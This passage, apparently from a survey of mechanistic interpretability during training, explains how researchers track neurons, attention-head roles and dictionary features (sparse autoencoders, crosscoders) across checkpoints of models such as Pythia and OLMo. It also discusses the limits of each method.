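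The same neuron also affected "song", "road" and "film", and the method had not picked out "film". The method worked much worse in early layers. Ablating one neuron in the first layer changed predictions involving 330 different words, and the method had identified eight of them. Still, the approach is promising for studying training because it records the step at which each change happened. It could show when a neuron began to respond to examples about war, even between saved checkpoints. These models were also trained with plain SGD, so Adam can't be the reason single neurons mattered.

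In larger models, a different kind of evidence has made neurons look better than they did a few years ago. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb and expressed a circuit's success as its *faithfulness*:

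(score with only the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating them removed almost all of the preference. Circuits built from dictionary features were no smaller. Part of the improvement over earlier studies came from RelP, which estimates every neuron's effect in one backward pass through a linearised version of the model. The rest came from measuring neurons directly after the nonlinear function, whereas earlier studies had measured the MLP's output, after another matrix multiplication. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, as we would expect if the nonlinear function is what makes an axis special.

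Single neurons sometimes had large effects. Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues point out that neurons are also practical for studying training because they are available at every checkpoint, while a learned dictionary takes extra computation.

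The case for neurons is weaker elsewhere in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 *transcoders*, which are dictionaries that approximate an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, over half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, but early layers had few such matches. Neurons were also worse at detecting very specific patterns, such as particular two-word phrases. The best dictionary feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron did so in almost none.

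All the results for large models come from fully trained networks. They make late MLP neurons reasonable units to follow. But a circuit's members can change during training, as happened with the attention heads described earlier, so one would have to search for them again at each checkpoint.

### Comparing whole layers

We can avoid the question of which neuron does what by treating a layer as a single object. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced an early and influential way to do this. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis compares two versions of a layer, such as the same layer at two checkpoints, in four steps:

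1. Run both versions on the same inputs and record each neuron's responses as a list of numbers.
2. Apply SVD to each version and keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. The discarded directions are mostly noise.
3. Find the mixture of directions in one version and the mixture in the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one version runs out of directions.
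4. Average the correlations.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with responses A and B, and at a later checkpoint their responses are A + B and A − B. Both neurons have changed, but the layer contains the same information. SVCCA compares the layer as a whole rather than neuron by neuron, so it gives a similarity of 1 as long as its SVD step keeps both directions.

Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of image classifiers at each stage of training with their final versions. Layers close to the input generally settled first, with some exceptions at the very top. This suggested that lower layers could safely stop training early, so the researchers tried freezing layers one after another from the bottom up. Doing so saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

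In an image network, 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a layer with 512 neurons, while 100 selected neurons did worse than the first 20 directions. The small neuron circuits in Llama don't necessarily contradict this result, because the image experiment tested all the network's classes at once, whereas the Llama circuits concern subject-verb agreement, which is one narrow behaviour. A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if the layer's overall activity is spread across many.

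### Two numbers for a layer

SVCCA always needs a second version of the layer for comparison, which is usually the final one. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe each layer on its own with two numbers. They run 96 long documents through a model and examine the residual stream after each layer. For one document, δ is the difference between the average vector of its tokens and the average over the tokens of the other documents. The covariance matrix C describes how the document's own tokens vary around their average. The two coordinates are

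u = |δ|² / √tr(C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first measures how far a document stands apart from the others relative to its internal spread. The second is the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. If they vary equally in k perpendicular directions, d_C = k. If they vary in two directions with variances 9 and 1, then d_C = 100/82, or about 1.2, since one direction dominates. Rotating the stream or multiplying it by a constant changes neither number, so the outlier axes that Adam creates don't matter. Stretching one direction more than another does change them.

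These coordinates settled in the same small region in the deeper layers of eight trained models from five architecture families. In most of the 156 versions with random weights, they drifted away from that region. Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of documents' deep-layer states that fell in the region rose from almost none to the vast majority, which they interpret as a phase transition. But Pythia has no public checkpoint between those two steps, so we can't tell from these data whether the share jumped suddenly or rose steadily over half a billion tokens.

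At step 0, Pythia's deep layers already lay in the region where trained models end up, so u and d_C did not distinguish the untrained network from a trained one. Song and colleagues needed a third quantity, which measures how much each layer's movement through the diagram continues the previous layer's. It was about 0.29 in networks with random weights and close to zero in trained ones, and in Pythia it dropped between the same two checkpoints. They leave open which coordinates would be best. They connect d_C to earlier work on pretraining, which found that the effective rank of representations, another measure of how many directions they use, first falls and then rises. In Pythia-1.4B, d_C followed a similar pattern.

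Such summaries can show when a change happened but not what it was. The jump in Pythia came well before the stage when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in other models, so it probably reflects something else, but the two coordinates don't show what. If a layer stopped representing whether a noun is plural and began to represent whether a sentence is a question, with the same variance in a different direction, d_C would stay the same, and so would u if δ kept its length. SVCCA could detect that the layer had changed, but researchers would still have to ablate parts of it to learn that it no longer represented plurals.

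## Do attention heads keep their roles as training goes on?

Attention heads are larger than neurons and smaller than layers. Pythia-160M has 144 of them, few enough to list, and each produces an *attention pattern* that a person can read. The pattern is a table with a row for each position in the text, showing how the head divides its attention, which adds up to 1, among that position and the earlier ones. The pattern determines where the head gets its information, and the head's value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. When a head does a recognisable job, researchers name it after that job. The names usually come from fully trained models, so a head that fits its name at the last checkpoint may have done something else earlier.

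### How to score a head for a role

An induction head continues repeated sequences, so researchers test for one by giving the model some random tokens twice in a row:

cup red fog tin cup red fog tin

An induction head attends from the second "cup", at position 5, to "red" at position 2, because "red" followed the first "cup". It should likewise attend from position 6 to 3, from 7 to 4 and from 8 to 5. If the weights in these four cells of the attention pattern are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the head's induction score is their average, 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would score 0.16. The tokens are random so that only the repetition connects "cup" with "red".

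Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used this score and three others:

| Role | What the head does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | Average attention on that token in a repeated random sequence |
| Name-moving | Attends to a name and copies it to the output | Share of names that would be among the top five predictions if the head attended only to them |
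| Copy suppression | Lowers the probability of a word that is already in the text and that the model is about to repeat | Share of the head's effect on predictions that suppression alone explains |
| Succession | Raises the next item in a series, such as "Wednesday" after "Tuesday" | Share of numbers, days and months for which the head favours the correct next item |

These scores pass the reparameterisation test. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between a head's value and output matrices doesn't change the scores, and if we swap two heads in a layer, the scores move with the heads. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a head does the job. The name-moving score assumes perfect attention to the name, so a head could score 1 without ever attending to a name. We need ablation to test whether the model uses the head for this job.

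### When the roles appear

Induction heads are the classic example of a role that appears during training. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence in 2022 that these heads are a primary mechanism behind in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. One line of evidence was that the heads emerged at the same point in training as a sharp increase in in-context learning. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position information about the token before it. The induction head can then find the position whose previous token matches the current one. This explains why Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads only in models with more than one layer.

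Tigges and colleagues asked what happens to such heads over a much longer run. They studied four tasks:

- Indirect object identification: after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should choose a number above 32.
- Gendered pronouns: it should continue a sentence about Paul with "he".
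- Subject-verb agreement, as in the Llama experiment described earlier.

Tigges and colleagues searched for a circuit for each task at the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Ablating the connections one by one would have taken too long, so they used *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*. For each connection between two components, this method estimates how the loss would change if the connection carried its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. It multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, which it averages over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs because the gradient at a single point describes only tiny changes. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance, using at most 5% of the connections.

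In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in indirect object identification. These token counts correspond to about steps 1,000 to 4,000, a range in which the public checkpoints give only an approximate order of events. The timing was similar for models of different sizes, which may be partly because they were trained on the same text.

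### Roles that outlast their heads

Early in training, heads acquired roles as the model acquired abilities. Later, some heads lost their roles, but the model's performance on the tasks didn't drop. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 (L4H6) became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, L5H9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as L11H0 became more of a successor head.

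To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M identifies the indirect object. Three steps do most of the work:

1. Induction heads, and in larger models also duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to direct the name-movers to the other name.
3. The name-movers copy "Mary", while copy suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

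For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the known heads by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute to that step. Suppose ablating every head that feeds the name-movers reduces the model's preference for "Mary" by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads reduces it by 1.2. The S-inhibition heads account for 60% of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, these shares were generally above 50% once the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the name-movers and copy suppression heads together. The shares stayed fairly level even when individual heads changed roles.

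Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persists. Their measure could have contradicted this, because the shares would have dropped if heads of an unknown type had taken over. But it is a loose test of whether the algorithm stayed the same, since a share of 50% leaves half of a step to unclassified heads. To count towards the first step, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and a manual check of its attention. They also tested the algorithm's stability on only one task. The evidence supports the claim that the same types of head carry out much of the algorithm in the same order, but it doesn't establish that the model carries out the same computation.

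A head, such as L4H6, is a particular block of weights, while a role, such as name-moving, is a job that different heads can do at different times. Our coordinate can be either one head's score for a role or the total score of all the heads in the circuit. If one head's score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.8, both heads' scores change a great deal but the total stays at 0.9. A researcher who followed only the first head might conclude that the model was losing an ability.

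Total scores can also mislead. The total successor score in the Pythia circuits eventually declined, but performance on the greater-than task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a larger effect. A total counts a head's score the same whether or not the model's output depends on that head. The shares in the indirect-object analysis avoid this problem because they measure effects on the output.

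### How many of the heads stay?

The identity test requires a measure of how much a circuit's membership changes. Tigges and colleagues used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits {A, B, C, D} and {C, D, E, F} share two of six components, so their similarity is 0.33, although each contains half of the other. A change in size also lowers the similarity, so a circuit that loses half of its components and gains none has a similarity of only 0.5 to its earlier version.

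They compared each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and smoothed the results over time. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, but the gendered-pronoun circuits sometimes changed a lot even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit rose overall but fluctuated between checkpoints. The search may cause some of these fluctuations, because a component that barely helps the circuit reach 80% can drop out after a small change in its score.

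*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found substantial turnover with a different method. It scored every head for induction at selected checkpoints of Pythia-1B and two other open models of similar size, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. This screen identified two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, yet the early and final circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33. The two results are compatible. For example, if the final circuit has three heads and the early one contains two of them plus three others, the early circuit includes two-thirds of the final one, but the circuits share only two of six distinct heads, a similarity of 0.33.

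*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a shorter experiment, in which a model with 124 million weights finished training on one collection of web text and then continued training on another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the continuation, a Jaccard similarity of 1. But the continuation covered only about half a billion tokens of fairly similar English text, and the model was already well trained. By comparison, L4H6 in Pythia-160M kept its role for about 26 billion tokens before losing it.

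Individual neurons can keep their roles during training even when attention heads don't. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random starts. At step 512, no model got more than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0%, and it ended training at 94.8%. Two heads carried the information about the subject early in training, but a third head did so later.

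Yao and colleagues also searched for the neurons at the subject's position that accounted for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. They found 21 such neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of these were still in the set at the end of training. A group of neurons remained relevant throughout training, but the head that carried their information changed. The concern in the previous section that a circuit's neurons might need a new search at every checkpoint was therefore partly unnecessary for this task, at least after the first few thousand steps, though the same concern was justified for heads.

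### When the score and the role come apart

All of this assumes that a head's role score tracks its role, but Xu's study of circuit formation shows that it doesn't always. Some early induction heads later became *attention sinks*, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is. Ablating these heads no longer affected induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, and induction still depended on them because finding an earlier copy of a token is part of the task. Their induction scores fell anyway, so a circuit based on the scores alone would have left them out.

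A head can also have two roles at once. By the end of training, all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia-1B were first-token heads in Xu's classification, and one of them, L4H4, was also an induction head. Xu scored all heads for induction separately because giving each head a single label would have hidden this overlap.

A head's attention pattern and its function can also appear at different times. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) looked at heads in OLMo 1B that were first-token heads by the end of training. At step 1,000, they gave the first token less attention than they gave an ordinary position, but ablating them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched control heads. In a Pythia model at step 512, a set of heads already had its attention pattern but lacked the function. Relying on a role score alone could therefore date a role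 too late or too early.

The rest of the network also affects a head's role. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a step-by-step circuit search added head L14H1 eighteenth at the step 1,000 checkpoint, second at three intermediate checkpoints and fifth at the final one. The paper distinguishes the information a head represents from how the surrounding network uses its output, and either can change without the other.

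### Backup heads

When L11H0 seems to take over from L5H9, it may not be learning the role from scratch. Some models contain *backup heads*, which contribute little until another head stops working. Researchers use the term *self-repair* when the rest of the network compensates for a removed head. For example, if a head adds 2 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5.

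Backups are hard to find by ordinary ablation. Of GPT-2-small's 144 heads, eight are documented backups for the three main name-movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 of a random ranking. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the main name-movers were removed, the probability rose to 0.94.

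So a head may be able to do a job long before ablation shows that the model depends on it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair plausibly helps keep performance stable when heads change roles, but they didn't test this. The GPT-2 result comes from a finished model, so it doesn't show whether L11H0 was ever a backup. Testing that would require removing L5H9 at earlier checkpoints and checking whether L11H0 compensates. Some evidence suggests that self-repair changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on indirect object identification and found that self-repair around one name-mover, L9H9, increased steadily before changing abruptly. The paper hypothesises that the number of backup heads grew.

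### Do separate runs put the same role in the same place?

If places matter, then networks trained from different random starts should develop similar heads at similar depths. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested this on 26 configurations of small language models. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with two, four or eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer one. The comparison has four steps:

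1. Give two copies the same prompt and write out each head's attention pattern as one long list of numbers.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of a head in one copy with every head in the same layer of the other. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns that never attend to the same positions score 0.
3. Average each pair's similarity over 100 prompts and keep the best match.
4. Average the best matches over all the other copies.

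Matching heads this way avoids relying on their order within a layer, which is arbitrary. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Stability dipped further in deeper models, usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Using AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with a separate weight-decay step, clearly improved stability in 8- and 12-layer models and hardly changed their performance. The improvement was small in shallow models with MLPs.

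The value of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline for unrelated heads. Two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will have similar patterns even if they add different information to the residual stream. The measure is also biased upward on short prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention pattern is the same. If two heads each attend to just one token at every position and never agree after the first row, their similarity is 0.2 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.02 on a prompt of 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may come from the measure.

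They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different sets of heads can add up to a similar result. However, they measured the stream with a different similarity score, so we can't tell from the gap between the two numbers exactly how much more stable it is.

Heads with similar attention patterns can have different causal roles. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested causal roles in six copies of a model with 51 million weights, all of which learned to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing any one of them alone left it at 0.60 or above. In another copy, the same method picked out four heads in the last two layers. The two copies differ by more than the labelling of their heads, because swapping heads between layers generally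 changes the function the model computes.

The paper's evidence that each copy uses its own heads is less clear. Its summary chart shows no effect from removing heads that matter in a different copy. But its detailed results show that removing the first copy's four heads from the second copy reduced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.25, about as much as removing the second copy's own heads. The random heads removed for comparison came only from the last two layers, so perhaps removing any four heads from the first layer would have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

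### Are roles just the researcher's tasks?

A critic could say that roles persist because researchers define them by the tasks they chose to study. Tigges and colleagues note that the name-mover role is specific to tasks like indirect object identification, and that nobody had characterised what these heads do across ordinary text. If L4H6 stopped copying names at 30 billion tokens, it may have become less useful in general or started doing something more common that the name-moving score doesn't measure. Broad categories can also make roles look stable, since two quite different heads may both count as induction heads.

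The choice of inputs matters even after the researcher has chosen the roles. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles using inputs from its own task because a head's role depends on what the model is reading. Its labels stayed the same across different samples of inputs for 77% to 87% of heads. Some of that agreement is likely by chance, because 35% to 63% of the heads shared one label, attention sink. Changing which position counted as the induction target also changed the labels of about 13% of heads.

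Ablation answers part of the criticism, as it did for the Fourier frequencies in modular addition. In the first copy of the codeword model, removing the four important heads hurt recall far more than removing four others in the same layer. But ablation on a chosen task can confirm only that a head matters for that task. It can't show whether the head also does other things, or even whether the task is its main function.

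One alternative is to look for heads that specialise without naming a role first. Xu did this by measuring the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies across examples. In the first copy of the codeword model, this number rose from about 2 to more than 20 for the four important heads as the model learned the task. At first each head's output was nearly the same for every example, and later it depended on the codeword. The measure needed no labels, but Xu computed it at the position where the model had to recall the codeword, so the method still relied on knowing the task. In the models with a billion weights, the highest-ranked heads were general-purpose ones in the first two layers rather than the induction heads, so the measure can detect specialisation without showing what a head specialises in.

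Refined local learning coefficients measure how the loss on chosen data responds to changes in one head's weights. They also avoid a fixed list of roles, but they still depend on the choice of data. Any method that describes heads one at a time will poorly capture directions of weight change that are spread over all of them.

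## How are dictionary features followed from one checkpoint to the next?

Neurons and attention heads keep their place in the network throughout training, even when their roles change, but dictionary features have no fixed place. Researchers learn a separate dictionary from the activations at each checkpoint, and the numbering starts over each time, so feature 17 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 17 in the next. To say when a feature appeared or how it changed, researchers first need a rule for deciding whether two features at different checkpoints are the same.

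### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let x be an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. A sparse autoencoder computes how active each feature i is and then rebuilds x from the active features:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and the b terms are constants. The values of fᵢ(x) over many inputs make up the feature's firing pattern. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to reduce the average of

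|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each decoder direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two features can reconstruct it with activities of 3 and 4, or the third can reconstruct it alone with an activity of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Another common design, the top-k autoencoder, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token.

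### Matching the features of separate dictionaries

One way to follow features is to train a dictionary independently at each checkpoint and pair up the features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* did this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). It trained top-k autoencoders with k = 32 on four layers of each model and recorded every feature's activity on the same 20,000 tokens. It then correlated the features' activity between neighbouring checkpoints and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Paired features count as the same feature if their correlation is at least 0.5, and the rest count as births and deaths.

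Pairing features to maximise the total correlation doesn't always match each feature with the one most similar to it. Suppose an old feature A correlates at 0.8 with a new feature C and at 0.7 with a new feature D, while an old feature B correlates at 0.7 with C and at 0.2 with D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.4. The procedure therefore links A to D, although A is more similar to C.

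The threshold of 0.5 is also fairly lenient. If a feature fires equally strongly on every token in a small set and later fires on only some of them, the correlation is roughly the square root of the fraction that remains, so a feature can lose three-quarters of its firings and still count as the same feature. But two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ, so some deaths may not reflect any change in the model.

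### Starting each dictionary from the last one

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) start each autoencoder from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder and train it briefly on the new activations. Each feature keeps its index, so their method, SAE-Track, can follow it without matching features between checkpoints. Reusing the weights also saves computation. For Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each.

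SAE-Track relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most the learning rate times two constants, one bounding the gradient and the other bounding the activation's sensitivity to the weights. But most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between two of them is 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that strict tracking is impractical and describe SAE-Track as a tool for study.

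A feature can keep the same index while its meaning changes. At step 0, one feature fires on the word "firm" in both "firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its top examples all refer to companies, such as "law firm". SAE-Track treats this as one feature whose meaning became narrower. The matching method would also count one feature if companies made up more than a quarter of the original firings. Otherwise, it would count the death of one feature and the birth of another.

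"Firm" is an example of a *token-level* feature. A *concept-level* feature fires on several related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". To measure when a feature forms, Xu and colleagues take the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint and look at the model's activations on those inputs at earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure at each checkpoint is the average cosine similarity among these activations, minus the average for random inputs.

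Token-level features typically score high from the start, as expected, because identical tokens have identical embeddings even in an untrained network. Concept-level features generally start low, and most rise gradually. Like the restricted loss in modular addition, the measure works backwards from the final network, so it can't detect a concept the network used early and later dropped.

Decoder directions often kept turning after a feature's meaning had settled. Xu and colleagues also ran SAE-Track in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first, and got similar curves. Early features filling up the dictionary therefore does not fully explain the convergence. But both runs pass weights from one checkpoint to the next, so some of the continuity comes from the method.

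### Training one dictionary on many checkpoints

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary from several checkpoints at once. The researcher runs the same text through all of them, which gives activations a₁(x), a₂(x) and so on for each token x. Every checkpoint has its own encoder, but the crosscoder adds up their results to get a single activity for each feature:

fᵢ(x) = σ(eᵢ,₁ · a₁(x) + eᵢ,₂ · a₂(x) + … + bᵢ)

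where σ is a function, such as ReLU, that sets weak activity to zero. Each checkpoint t then has its own decoder:

âₜ(x) = b₀,ₜ + f₁(x)d₁,ₜ + f₂(x)d₂,ₜ + …

The loss adds up the errors and penalties over all the checkpoints:

Σₜ |aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)|² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)·|dᵢ,ₜ|)

In the simplest version, Ω(z) = z and decoder vectors can have any length. If a feature doesn't help rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, a long decoder vector there increases both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it. The length |dᵢ,ₜ|, or *decoder norm*, therefore measures how strong the feature is at checkpoint t. Norms of 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 4 at four checkpoints would mean the feature appeared between the second and third checkpoints, then doubled in strength by the fourth.

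Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, mostly on a middle layer. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. To test whether the decoder norm measures a feature's strength, they trained linear classifiers to predict from one checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers' error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so a feature was easier to read from the activations where its norm was larger.

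The features that existed at initialisation weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can appear in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%), so those that passed 60% survived nearly to the end. Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, turning by about 90 degrees, and rotated slowly after that.

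### Token frequencies first, features later

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of the new features have formed. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a *statistical learning phase* and a *feature learning phase*. In the statistical phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. The differences between these frequencies in real text and the model's predictions quickly became small, while the loss approached the lowest level a model could reach using only these frequencies. Further improvement then came from sparse features.

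They also measured how much of the layer's space the features use. If d̂ᵢ is the decoder vector dᵢ rescaled to length 1, the feature's *dimensionality* at a checkpoint is

Dᵢ = |dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions, like the pair that shared one neuron in the earlier superposition example, have a dimensionality of 1/2 each. The features' total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it reached about 70% of the layer's dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones.

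The evidence about token frequencies is strong, partly because it doesn't depend on the crosscoder. It is harder to show that few new features formed in the statistical phase. Including a feature that exists at only one or two early checkpoints does little to reduce the crosscoder's total loss, so the dictionary may leave it out. But Ge and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, and these reconstructed the activations about as well as the crosscoder did, so it seems unlikely that the dictionary leaves out much.

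Within the feature learning phase, simpler features tended to appear earlier. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature was strongest, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

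The induction features appeared much later than the induction heads that Tigges and colleagues dated to about step 1,000 in most of their Pythia models. Model size could explain some of the difference, since none of those models had more than 2.8 billion weights. A head that continues any repeated sequence may also form long before the model has features for particular kinds of repetition.

The crosscoder also has trouble following a feature whose meaning changes, because it gives each feature one firing pattern for all checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' version ignores weak activity where the decoder norm is low, but otherwise only the feature's strength and direction can vary. The crosscoder therefore can't represent "firm" as one feature that narrows from both senses of the word to companies alone. It would need one feature that covers both senses and weakens, and another that covers only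 companies and strengthens.

Ge and colleagues found a case of this kind in a feature for long texts with repeated passages. A dictionary with 6,144 items split it into three features that existed at different times, while one with 98,304 items split it into eight. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was active at each checkpoint. Counting births and deaths would therefore make the concept's history look much more eventful in the larger dictionary.

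### Comparing what features do

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compare a feature's indirect effects. They estimate how much the model's preference for the correct word would drop if the feature's activity were zero, using integrated gradients as Tigges and colleagues did for circuits. For two checkpoints, the *relative indirect effect* is

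RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

With two checkpoints, a RelIE of 0 means the feature matters only at the first, and 1 means it matters only at the second. With three, RelIE lists each checkpoint's share of the total indirect effect, so indirect effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 give (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The crosscoder's index still identifies the feature, but RelIE describes the feature's history by how much a task depends on it at each checkpoint relative to the others.

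Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints where the activations or the accuracy on subject-verb agreement changed noticeably. In Pythia-1B, this accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The table gives RelIE for some features from a Pythia crosscoder.

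| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that the models move from features for particular tokens towards more abstract ones. The examples fit this, although the "woman" feature loses most of its share and then regains some. This crosscoder has no checkpoints between 4 and 286 billion tokens, so we can't tell when that happened.

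RelIE also discards the sign and overall size of a feature's effects. A feature that raises the preference for the correct word by 0.2 at one checkpoint and lowers it by 0.2 at another has a RelIE of 0.5, the same as a feature that helps equally at both, however large or small its effects. Bayazit and colleagues make tiny effects less of a problem by annotating only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. Analysts also need the signed effects to detect a feature that has switched from helping to harming.

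### Following features in the output weights

The dictionaries so far describe activations, but *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fits a crosscoder to the weights of the *unembedding*, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. This matrix has one row for each vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. The crosscoder reconstructs every row at 32 checkpoints. Each token has one set of feature activities for the whole run, but each feature has a separate decoder direction at every checkpoint. A feature therefore represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction.

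This method needs no text, so its results don't depend on a sample of inputs. In three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, the dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in the rows, using about 1% to 2% of the features for each row. Fitting all the checkpoints together matters because feature directions can change a lot. If the unembedding's directions turn as sharply as those Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers, a dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint would describe the early ones badly.

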